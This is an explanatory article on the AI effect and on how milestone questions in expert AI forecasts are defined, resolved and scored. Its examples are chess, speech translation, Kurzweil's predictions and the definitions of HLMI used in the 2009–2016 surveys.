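# The AI effect and milestone questions in expert forecasts of AI

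## What the AI effect is and how a milestone question works

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a capability as artificial intelligence, or as intelligence at all, once machines have it and it becomes routine. Chess and speech translation are the usual examples. People in the field have noted this for about half a century, mostly to complain that critics discount achievements as soon as researchers make them.

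The AI effect also complicates AI forecasting. Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of AI researchers milestone questions, which ask when machines will be able to do a particular thing, or how likely they are to be able to do it by a given date. The forecast dates may be decades away, and in that time people may change their minds about what counts as intelligent. If the meaning of the question also changes, nobody can say afterwards whether the forecasters were right. Whether it changes depends on how the survey team designed the question and on which of several different changes has taken place.

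### The classic statements

The best-known statement of the AI effect is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979, called it Tesler's Theorem, and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler rejected that wording and, in his CV, gives it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He dates the remark to about 1970, but only from his own recollection, and the earliest printed source is Hofstadter's book.

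The difference matters because Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's is about intelligence itself. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they take to be unique to humans, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. His mention of animals fits a remark about intelligence better than one about a research field.

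*Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's early history of AI, describes critics who responded to each new success, from good checkers onwards, by saying "That's not thinking". Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces the passage under the heading "The AI Effect", and writers usually cite it to page 204 of the book's 2004 edition. The first edition, published in 1979, already had two chapters on the critics of AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly said in *Wired* in March 2002 that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, people dismiss it as just computation.

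Alan Turing described the core of the AI effect as early as 1948, in a report that closed with a section titled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". He wrote that two people may look at the same machine and only one of them consider it intelligent, because the other has found out the rules of its behaviour. Gonçalves (2025) quotes the report in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* and calls the AI effect the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, the readiness to see intelligence in a simple program. The ELIZA effect is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot.

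These authors agree on the pattern but not on its cause. Turing and Brooks attribute it to knowledge of the mechanism, Tesler to a wish to keep intelligence human, and McCorduck, writing for the website Edge, to a social rather than scientific definition of "thinking". *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) adds that people reserve the word "intelligent" for what is both good and rare, so a skill stops counting as intelligent when a machine makes it available to everyone. Its evidence comes from tests of human beings. Numerical calculation was part of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's Primary Mental Abilities tests of 1938, but test designers downgraded it after calculating machines made correct arithmetic common, even though people still valued the skill.

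The causes of the AI effect have different implications for forecasting. If people stop calling a system intelligent because they understand how it works, a system that nobody understands should keep that label for longer. If they stop because they want to protect human uniqueness, an opaque system should keep the label no longer than a transparent one.

### What "moving the goalposts" runs together

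Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe two tests of intelligence that have lost credibility. Chess lost it once engines could beat masters by mechanical search. The other is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human. They think large language models have effectively passed it. In March 2026 they still accepted one marker of real understanding, the ability to explain and defend the thinking behind a new proof or artwork, but they asked whether people would have to move the goalposts again if machines managed that too.

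The trouble with the phrase is that it covers at least three kinds of change, and only some of them damage a forecast.

Relabelling happens when people stop calling a working system AI, though nobody disputes what it does. Packt's *always one step ahead* gives the example of A* search, a method for finding the shortest route through a network of points. Many video games use it to steer characters around obstacles. It was a novel AI technique in the 1960s, but programmers now regard it as an ordinary algorithm. McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb whatever AI researchers get to work, leaving the researchers with the problems they have not solved.

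When people raise the standard, by contrast, they do dispute the achievement, because they now demand better performance for the same milestone to count as met. For example, a machine that once had to match an ordinary adult must now match a specialist, or match the ordinary adult without ever making an absurd mistake.

Revising a milestone is justified when people discover that the task never measured what they thought it did. In the book that made Tesler's remark famous, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might well refuse a game out of boredom. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who recalls the prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, thought it far-fetched even in 1979. Still, it was a clear hypothesis about what chess skill requires, and later chess machines refuted it. People who stopped treating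 chess skill as evidence of general intelligence when they saw how those machines worked had learned something about what chess requires.

When a machine succeeds at a task and someone then says the task didn't need intelligence, justified revision and excuse-making can look identical. Whether the claim is justified depends on what the task was for. If the task defines intelligence, a machine that does it is intelligent, whatever its mechanism. But if the task was only evidence of some broader ability, the mechanism matters because it may show that the evidence was poor. The timing of the objection also helps distinguish revision from excuse-making. Gonçalves reports that Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until 1949, when critics dismissed it as a merely rule-bound game. They objected long before any machine played well, so they weren't reacting to a machine's success.

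### The five elements of a milestone question

The invented question *when will a machine summarise a news article as well as a person?* sounds clear enough, but two careful people could choose resolution dates ten years apart. The short wording leaves something open in each of the question's five elements.

| Element | What the short wording leaves open | One way to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which articles, in which language, at what length | 100-word summaries of that day's English-language newspaper reports |
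| System allowed | Whether a person may help, and whether a purpose-built program counts | Any software, with no human help once it has the article |
| Standard of performance | Which person, and how close a match | Readers who do not know the source prefer the machine's summary to a working editor's at least half the time |
| Feasible or achieved | Whether it is enough that somebody could build the system | Achieved: somebody has done it and made the result public |
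| Who decides | Whose reading of the words is final | Three named editors, who apply written rules |

The task and standard matter most when the milestone has a grand name, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects rival definitions of AGI. One requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the core domains of cognition. Another requires it to automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Others require discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize or measurable effects on the whole economy. Two experts who give different years for AGI may therefore expect the same future but be using different definitions.

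The history of the Turing test shows how much can depend on which systems are allowed. According to Gonçalves's reading of the original papers, Turing meant the test for machines that had learned to converse, and considered it cheating to engineer a machine specifically to pass. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in the early 1990s and was presented as a Turing test, attracted scripted chatbots instead. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests, at a time when nobody seriously believed that a machine could pass the test Turing had described.

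A task is feasible here if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year. It is achieved only when somebody has built such a system and made it public. A task that no company has a reason to automate can be feasible long before it is achieved. Achievement is much easier to verify, but its date depends on money and fashion as well as technology. Feasibility is closer to what most people want to know about AI, but it requires a judgement about something that nobody has done.

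Turing chose ordinary people over experts as the interrogators who would judge the machine, which was a defence against the AI effect. Gonçalves suggests that Turing made this choice partly because he expected experts to explain the machine's intelligence away.

In the news question, suppose that by 2035 every newspaper uses a summarising program that everyone calls "the text tool" and nobody calls AI. This relabelling changes none of the question's five elements. For example, the articles are the same, the program still works without help, and the new name doesn't affect whether readers prefer its summaries. The judges compare summaries without having to classify what produced them. Relabelling alone therefore cannot change the correct answer to a question that describes the task and never relies on the word "AI".

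The AI effect can change what a milestone question means if the question uses words whose meaning can shift, such as "AI", "understand" or "think". If a question asks when "an AI" will summarise the news, a judge in 2035 could say that a text tool that does this is only software. A survey team that has to use the word "AI" can reduce this risk with a broad definition. Klowden and Tao, for instance, define AI as computer tools for increasingly complex cognitive tasks, and expressly include chess engines, which a narrower definition might leave out. Even when the question keeps its meaning, the AI effect can mislead the people who answer it. An expert who no longer thinks of the text tool as AI may forget it when answering a survey on "progress in AI" and give a future date for something that has already happened.

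Raising the standard changes the level of performance that a milestone question requires. "As well as a person" might mean as well as a hurried teenager in one decade and as well as a senior editor in the next. Often the wording stays the same, but the judge reads "a person" more strictly than the forecasters did, so the standard changes through the choice of judge. A fixed human baseline, meaning the human performance with which the question compares the machine, removes most of this difference, as does a rule that requires the judge to use that baseline.

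Justified revision leaves the old question unchanged but changes what people may conclude from its answer. Suppose a program produces news summaries that satisfy readers by copying the first three sentences of each article, which works because reporters put the main facts at the top. Summarising the news would then be a poor measure of reading comprehension. The honest response is to record that machines met the milestone and write a new question with a harder task, perhaps summarising a novel. Declaring the old milestone unmet would misrepresent a new task as the old one.

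### Probabilities, years and scores

Experts rarely answer a milestone question with a single date. Some surveys fix the year and ask for a probability, such as the chance that machines will be able to do a task by 2030. Others fix the probability and ask for the year by which the chance reaches, for example, 50%. Each answer pairs a year with a probability, and several answers form a curve. An expert who answers 10% by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045 has described a cumulative probability, which can only stay level or rise over time. The 50% year, 2032, is the expert's median. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in 2032, because the expert also sees a 50% chance that it will happen later.

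Resolution is the decision on whether and when the milestone was met, made under written rules called the resolution criteria. A question with a deadline can resolve to "yes" as soon as a machine meets the criteria, but to "no" only after the deadline has passed.

Once a question has resolved, anyone can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

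Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The score over many questions is the average of the individual scores.

Suppose Ana gives the news question an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and Ben gives it 30%. At the deadline, the best program writes better summaries than an ordinary adult but worse ones than a professional editor. If the judge takes "a person" to mean an ordinary adult, the answer is yes. Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so Ana is much the better forecaster. If the judge takes it to mean a professional, the answer is no. Ana then scores 0.64 and Ben 0.09, so the ranking reverses even though the program and the forecasts are the same.

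A careful forecaster will allow for the possibility that the judge refuses to count a success. Under the Brier score, a person who believes that the chance of a "yes" is *q* and reports *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Here *q* is the chance that the judge will say yes, which may differ from the chance that the machine will do the task. If Ana is 80% sure that the machine will do the task, and sees one chance in four that the judge will refuse to count a success, the best report is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A reader who takes that 60% as a view about the technology will underestimate Ana's confidence in the machine.

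## Chess and speech translation: two milestones that became routine

Chess engines and translation software are both routine today, but judging whether the milestone had been reached required less interpretation of the forecaster's wording in chess. The rules of chess settle who has won, so there was little danger that a judge would refuse to count a success. No such rules settle whether speech translation has succeeded. In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that "translating telephones" would be in common use by 2009, and people have disagreed ever since about whether he was right, although anyone can now buy a phone that translates calls.

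### A chess champion within ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to American operations researchers, which he and Allen Newell published the following year. The two had recently written some of the first AI programs, and they made four predictions for the next ten years. The best known, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition".

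Their other predictions were that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. These were much harder to check. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But a human had posed the problem, so it is debatable whether the program "discovered" anything, and mathematicians could disagree about whether the theorem was important.

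Simon and Newell were extrapolating from limited but real progress. No chess program existed in 1950, and *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* recounts that Turing and others had to test their chess-playing procedures by hand. By 1957 Simon and Newell could point to a computer that played a fair game of checkers and several that could play chess at a basic level. They wrote their own chess program with Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and meant it to imitate the way grandmasters play. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the program took more than an hour per move.

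The deadline passed in 1967, or in 1968 counting from publication, with no machine close to the title. The best program of the time, MIT's Mac Hack, played in amateur tournaments at the level of a modest club player. IBM's Deep Blue first met the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and lost 4–2. An improved Deep Blue won the six-game rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, fulfilling Simon and Newell's prediction about thirty years late.

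Even this result needed some interpretation, because the championship title was not at stake when Deep Blue beat the champion. Hardly anyone reads the prediction so literally that the machine must hold the title. On that reading it may never come true, since the bodies that run the championship have kept it for humans, and the proviso would excuse Simon and Newell for ever. Kasparov also suspected that human players had helped the machine during the match, and IBM retired Deep Blue without giving him a rematch. If he had been right, the match would not have shown what a machine could do unaided. But in 2006 a program called Deep Fritz, running on a desktop computer, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2. Even someone who rejected the Deep Blue result would therefore date the milestone no more than about ten years later.

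Kurzweil also predicted, in a book he wrote in the 1980s, that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a review of his own record, Kurzweil (2010) lists this among his accurate predictions in half a sentence, but takes several pages to defend his prediction of the translating telephone.

### What the match meant

People argued far more about what Deep Blue's victory meant than about whether it had happened. Early researchers had taken up chess because they expected it to reveal something about intelligence. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), Newborn, a computer scientist and organiser of computer chess tournaments, recalls that the pioneers wanted a problem for studying how intelligent computers could be, and "backed into chess". The chess software company ChessBase describes building a program able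 to compete with the world champion as one of the field's first "grand challenge" problems. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter likewise expected that an unbeatable program would need general intelligence.

Informed people drew quite different conclusions from the matches with Kasparov. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a machine could get round deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. A year later the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He said Deep Blue really did think about chess, even if it could think about nothing else, just as an aeroplane really does fly. IBM told visitors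 to its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who had named the field, complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have done if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing.

IBM's denial is relabelling by the maker itself, and it had no bearing on who had won. Hofstadter's change of mind is a revision, and a reasonable one. Some arithmetic shows how the evidence could lose its force while the result stood. Suppose that a researcher in 1979 gives a future chess program a 10% chance of having broad intelligence. The researcher also thinks that a broadly intelligent program would have a 90% chance of beating the champion and a narrow one only a 5% chance. If the program wins, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

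P(broad | win) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

The researcher is now two-thirds sure that the program has broad intelligence. Then its builders explain that it wins by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and the researcher accepts that a narrow program could do this just as well. Changing the probability that a narrow program would win from 0.05 to 0.9 returns the probability of broad intelligence to 0.1, where it started. The program still beat the champion, but the win is no longer evidence of broad intelligence.

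The question about the match therefore still had a clear answer, but that answer was less informative than the forecasters had hoped. By the time anyone could resolve Simon and Newell's prediction, few researchers still believed that success at chess measured progress towards general intelligence.

### The translators of 1964

Translation entered expert forecasting a few years after chess, through Delphi, a method RAND researchers had developed to pool experts' judgements without a meeting. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for outlying ones, and then answer again. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels, with 82 respondents in all, four rounds of questions about developments over the next fifty years.

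Two of the panels gave dates for machine translation. The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered "Automated language translators", and the panel on automation considered an "Automatic language translator" with "correct grammar". Neither item mentioned speech. Gordon and Helmer charted the developments in date order, using the median year by which respondents gave each a 50% chance of having happened. Automated translators came between new ultra-light materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). The grammatical translator came between full tracking of air traffic (1974) and widespread automatic decision-making by managers (1979). Gordon and Helmer therefore included automatic translating machines in their sketch of the world in 1984.

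Two later reviewers counted translation as a success. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, listed it among the forecasts that were "on target", based on what he admitted was a cursory review of his own study. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, written for RAND, listed automated translators among the predictions that had come true. Both reviewers had a connection with the original work. More importantly, neither compared the date translators arrived with the date the panel had given. Without that comparison, their verdicts mean little, because a forecast of something possible will usually come true eventually.

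The comparison is awkward because machine translation arrived in stages. In April 1964, while Gordon and Helmer were finishing their study, the US National Academy of Sciences formed a committee on automatic language processing, known as ALPAC. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is remembered for its pessimism about machine translation and for the collapse of American funding that followed. Yet in 1970 the US Air Force began using SYSTRAN to turn Russian documents into rough English, and from 1977 METEO translated Canadian weather bulletins into French. The phrase "automated language translators" could mean rough or highly specialised programs like these, in which case the breakthroughs panel was right almost to the year. It could also mean programs that turn any ordinary text into fluent, grammatical prose, which did not arrive until neural networks took over in the mid-2010s, some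 forty years after the median date.

Gordon and Helmer were aware of the problem. For gradual developments, they asked respondents when the effect on society would stop being negligible. This was only a partial resolution rule, because it didn't specify who would measure the effect. They later admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had asked for specific dates for gradual developments. They defended their wording by noting that precision often requires legalistic language that would put respondents off.

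Gordon and Helmer did make one item more precise, and agreement on it improved. The automation panel first considered whether computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced this with a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and in the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English. Before the explanation, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. Afterwards it ran from 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. The respondents had also seen more of one another's arguments by then, so the change can't all be attributed to the explanation. But the explanation meant that nobody could later deny the machine had succeeded on the ground that it had answered the questions without really understanding them.

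### Japan's interpreting telephones

Japan made the interpreting telephone a national research goal. In 1986 ATR, an institute with government and industry backing, opened a laboratory devoted to it. In January 1993 ATR and its partners in the United States and Germany demonstrated translated calls between the three countries. The callers discussed only conference registration, and the translation would not have worked as well if they had changed the subject.

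Interpreting telephones also appeared in the Delphi surveys that Japan's government has run roughly every five years since 1971. Unlike RAND's reviewers, the organisers systematically went back through old surveys and classed each item as realised, partly realised or not realised. By their count, about two-thirds of the items from the first survey had come true at least in part some twenty years later.

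"Partly realised" is probably the right grade much of the time for a technology that arrives in stages. But it is broad enough that it could apply to the 1993 demonstration, a pocket device that translates a few hundred phrases, or a telephone service that translates every call badly. A reader who sees only the grade cannot tell which of these existed. Moving the grade to "realised" depends on how good the translation must be, which graders have to decide for themselves if the original item didn't specify it.

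### Kurzweil's telephone

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 a person would speak English and a Japanese friend would hear Japanese, and vice versa. Writing as if it were already 2009, he said this technology "is commonly used for many language pairs" and that personal computers routinely provide it. To resolve the forecast, a judge has to check whether the technology existed, whether people commonly used it, and whether it covered many language pairs.

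In his 2010 review, Kurzweil graded the prediction "essentially correct". He conceded that no translating telephone had been on sale as of June 2009, but that same month the company Sakhr launched an Arabic speech translator for phones, and in October an iPhone app called Jibbigo began translating between Spanish and English. He argued that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous, and said that Jibbigo had become the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. By his own account, however, the Japanese version came out only in 2010, so Jibbigo could not have helped the two friends in his example at the end of 2009.

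So the technology only just existed by the deadline. It is doubtful that it was in common use, and the language pairs Kurzweil could point to in December 2009 were too few to count as "many".

His review also contains two closely related forecasts for 2009, and he was not consistent in grading the three.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's grade | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People commonly use translating telephones for many language pairs | Essentially correct | Phone apps came out in 2009 and were already popular |
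| Hearing people commonly use listening machines that translate speech in real time | Correct | Jibbigo does this for five languages |
| Deaf people commonly use portable machines that turn speech into text | Partially correct | The technology exists, but its use by deaf people is not yet common |

Kurzweil explained that the listening machine was a translating telephone, which means he gave the same app two different grades. He marked down the machine for deaf people because few deaf people used it, but he could have made the same objection to the translators.

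Of the 147 forecasts for 2009, he counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He stressed the figure of 86%, which combines the correct and essentially correct forecasts. But he described the 12 essentially correct forecasts as likely to come true in the next year or two, so they had not come true on time. Without them the figure is 78%, which still relies on his own grading of the other 115.

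Kurzweil replied that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a year or two, so a short delay proved him right about the broad picture. He has a point. Missing a ten-year forecast by a few years is much better than missing it by thirty, as Simon and Newell did, and marking both as wrong hides the difference. Reporting how late each milestone was would show it. But counting a miss as a hit makes it impossible to compare his 86% with the record of a forecaster who counted late milestones as misses.

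Independent judges were more critical of Kurzweil's translating telephone forecast. An assessment written at the beginning of 2009 and carried by the blog Raritania (2012) placed it among the forecasts that were "clearly much further off". The writer acknowledged that a fair verdict had to wait until New Year's Day 2010, and the phone apps did appear before then. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling (2017) wrote that translating telephones were only then starting to emerge, eight years after the deadline. The New Atlantis reported that the journalist Alex Knapp had found most of the forecasts as a whole to be wrong. When 34 volunteers later made 3,078 judgements on 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, they rated more than half as strongly wrong, a considerably worse result than for 2009.

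Kling and Kurzweil may agree on all the facts. An app can top a download chart for a week while most phone owners have never translated a conversation, and "commonly used" doesn't specify which measure counts. The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving* noted that Kurzweil himself allowed that one could argue about the word, and remarked on how "sticky" it can be to adjudicate such predictions. A threshold, such as one phone owner in ten using speech translation at least once a month, would have settled the question.

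Without a threshold, an assessor's opinion of Kurzweil can affect the grade. A commenter on the blog post *Kurzweil's predictions* suggested giving the forecasts to raters who do not know who made them. Some raters would see a forecast as written and others would see its opposite, for example that translating telephones are *not* commonly used. If 60% of the first group agree with their version and 55% of the second agree with theirs, the total is 115%, and the extra 15 points suggest that people are inclined to accept whatever statement they are given. The test would show how much of a forecaster's score comes from the reader's goodwill, but it would not settle what "commonly" should mean.

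### Translating "as well as a person"

Kurzweil's translating telephone is now a standard product, whether or not its owners think of it as AI. Samsung added live call translation to its Galaxy phones in January 2024, and Google and Apple followed in 2025. Google's version speaks the translation in an imitation of the caller's voice, and Apple's also translates face-to-face conversations through earphones.

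Research systems were ahead of commercial products. In *Towards Achieving Human Parity on End-to-end Simultaneous Speech Translation via LLM Agent* (2024), Shanbo Cheng and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tested a system that translates while the speaker is still talking. Human raters judged how much of the information reached the listener. On real speech, with its hesitations and unclear passages, the system conveyed 81% of the information from Chinese into English and 78% from English into Chinese. The commercial and open-source systems they tested conveyed 35% and 42%, respectively.

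Suppose a forecaster in 1999 had asked when machines would translate speech as well as a person. As with the news summaries, the answer depends on which person the judge compares them to.

The most generous reading of the milestone requires only that travellers can use the machine in place of a helpful stranger who knows enough of both languages to sort out a hotel room or a train ticket. On this reading, the milestone was met for Spanish and English in October 2009, when Jibbigo came out. If a wider choice of languages is required, 2011 is a better date, because Google Translate's conversation mode covered 14 languages by that October. Kling's remark in 2017 does not count against either date, because he was looking for a technology in wide use, while a traveller needs only one that works when needed.

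A stricter judge compares the machine with an untrained bilingual, someone fluent in both languages who has never studied interpreting. The 2016 survey of AI researchers used a similar baseline for a question about translating text. This standard is lower than a professional's. In 2012 the paediatrician Glenn Flores and colleagues published a study of recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to American emergency departments. They found that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% of errors by untrained stand-ins, such as relatives or hospital staff.

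By 2024, machines could probably interpret between Chinese and English as well as an untrained bilingual. Interpreting while someone is still speaking takes training, and most people without it soon lose track of what is being said, so a system that conveys about 80% of the information is very likely doing better than they would. This is an inference from the difficulty of the task, and a firmer date would require testing bilinguals and machines on the same recordings. A judge who accepts only products on sale would choose a later year, because the commercial systems lagged far behind in the ByteDance test. The milestone remains unmet for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, because no speech translator exists for them.

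If "a person" means a professional interpreter, the question has no single date and should be considered unresolved as of December 2026. Good interpreting means different things at conferences, in courtrooms and at hospital bedsides. A conference audience can tolerate a dropped sentence that would be serious in a witness's testimony, and a hospital interpreter may have to notice that a patient has misunderstood and stop to ask. A high score for conveying information from Chinese speeches is mainly evidence about conference work in one pair of languages. It leaves open how machines compare with professionals elsewhere, and it is not evidence that they fall short there.

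A forecaster could make the professional version answerable by naming the setting, the languages and the measure of error, and having interpreters and machines translate the same recordings for raters who do not know which is which. Simon and Newell's proviso would also be useful here. In 2024 American health regulators required a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts, and a court or hospital may insist on a human interpreter for similar reasons. A question about when machines will *replace* professional interpreters could therefore stay open for years after the machines become good enough, just as the world chess championship is still closed to programs that could beat every player in it.

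## How expert surveys worded their milestones, 2009 to 2019

Most researchers who surveyed AI experts from 2009 onwards asked when a machine would be able to do whatever people can, a much broader milestone than a single skill such as chess or speech translation. They had to describe it in a sentence or two so that busy respondents would read it. Each team tried to improve on the wording of earlier surveys. Their changes usually fixed the problems they were meant to fix, but most also introduced new ones.

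*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collected several older polls that relied on the word "intelligence". In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would be before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". In 2006 the audience at AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, voted on when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of those who voted, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. Such wording gives no protection against the AI effect, because anyone who decides that a skill never needed intelligence can agree that machines have the skill and still say the milestone is as far off as before.

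### From intelligence to professions

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) replaced the single human level with four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. It surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. A magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), described passing the Turing test as "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human".

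Because the milestones were separate, the experts could disagree about what each would show. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person. Another warned that language software might pass a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child", which is a reason people might later have to revise that milestone.

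The median respondent gave a 50% chance of the third-grade milestone by 2030, the Turing test by 2040 and Nobel-quality science by 2045. But the Turing test has several versions. AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, notes in its review *AGI-09 Survey* that some participants asked which version the survey team meant. The team told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. Since the team gave this advice only verbally, other participants may have had the shorter test in mind, and the 2040 median may combine forecasts of two different events.

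Müller and Bostrom defined their milestone by jobs instead of tests or intelligence. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, including the participants of two conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose a new name because terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" would have associated the survey with particular camps. They also based the definition on behaviour, so a judge would have to assess the machine's work, whether or not anyone called the machine intelligent.

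They later regretted the word "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. In an economy with 1,000 professions, where the 200 largest employ 80% of workers, a machine that mastered those 200 could do most workers' jobs but only a fifth of the professions.

The phrase "a typical human" was no clearer, and one expert wrote back that they could not tell what it meant. It might mean a typical member of the profession or of the public. A typical member of the public cannot remove an appendix, so on the second reading even a very bad robot surgeon might meet the standard.

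### "Every task", and the meaning of "unaided"

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts and academic collaborators ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the name HLMI but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

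This removed both of the phrases that had caused trouble. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team made the change partly because it feared that people had taken the older definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. A stricter definition should produce later dates, and on the version of the question most like the older ones, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2057, compared with medians of 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. But the new survey also had different respondents, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the definition. The change makes comparison with older surveys harder, but it doesn't damage the new forecasts, because the team made it openly and before anyone answered.

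"Unaided" rules out human help, which a sensible judge would take to mean help given while the machine is doing the task. A program that reads medical scans well only when a radiologist checks its work would not count, and neither would a telephone service that passes difficult callers to a person. Earlier human contributions would not disqualify a machine, because people will always have designed it and supplied its training data, and may have repaired it.

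The survey also told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. Without this exception, a single job that the law reserves for people could postpone HLMI forever. But jury service is the only example given, and the boundary is hard to draw. Anyone judging whether HLMI had arrived would have to decide whether being human is an intrinsic advantage in a hospital chaplain's work, or whether machines just do that work badly.

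The last instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could drive every lorry more safely and cheaply than people, but the law still required a driver, lorry driving would count as a task that machines can do. HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still had their jobs. The answer does not depend on politics, customers' tastes or how slowly organisations buy the machines, but employment figures cannot resolve the question.

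Some respondents received a question about occupations instead. It defined full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when it would be possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation better than human workers and at lower cost. The same instructions about juries and feasibility applied.

### The 32 tasks and the feasibility clause

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random. The team counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory with ample resources could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to.

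With the clause, the date does not depend on whether anyone wants the result. One of the tasks was a five-kilometre race through city streets between a robot and the fastest human runners, which no laboratory has much reason to enter.

The drawback is that, unless a laboratory builds the system, a judge has to estimate what a year's work would have achieved. A sceptic can accept every result and still say that the remaining work would take three years.

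The human baseline varied widely by task. A machine had to match a typical human at transcribing speech, the median clothing store employee at folding laundry, and a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language. It had only to match a novice at an unfamiliar computer game, but in *StarCraft II* it had to beat the best players at least half the time. Some tasks had no human baseline, such as assembling any LEGO set from the instructions, which also had no time limit.

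These are mostly good, specific baselines, but the published summary of the survey blurred them. Respondents forecast when AI would translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". In the abstract, Grace and colleagues report a forecast that AI will "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. The caption to their main chart describes all the milestones as matching or surpassing expert or professional performance, although they include this translation task and transcription at the level of a typical human. Anyone who used the abstract to check the forecast in 2024 would have applied a higher standard than the respondents did.

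The task titles could also mislead. AI Impacts warned readers not to compare the task "math research" with the occupation "AI researcher", which appeared in another part of the survey. An occupation includes everything the person does at work, so machines should be able to do the research task before the whole job.

### The moving human baseline

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL attach no date to "human workers". The phrase could mean workers as they were in 2016 or workers at the time of the judgement, who will have much better tools. "Unaided" does not settle this, because it describes only the machines. Imagining workers without tools would not help either, since office workers in 2016 already depended on computers.

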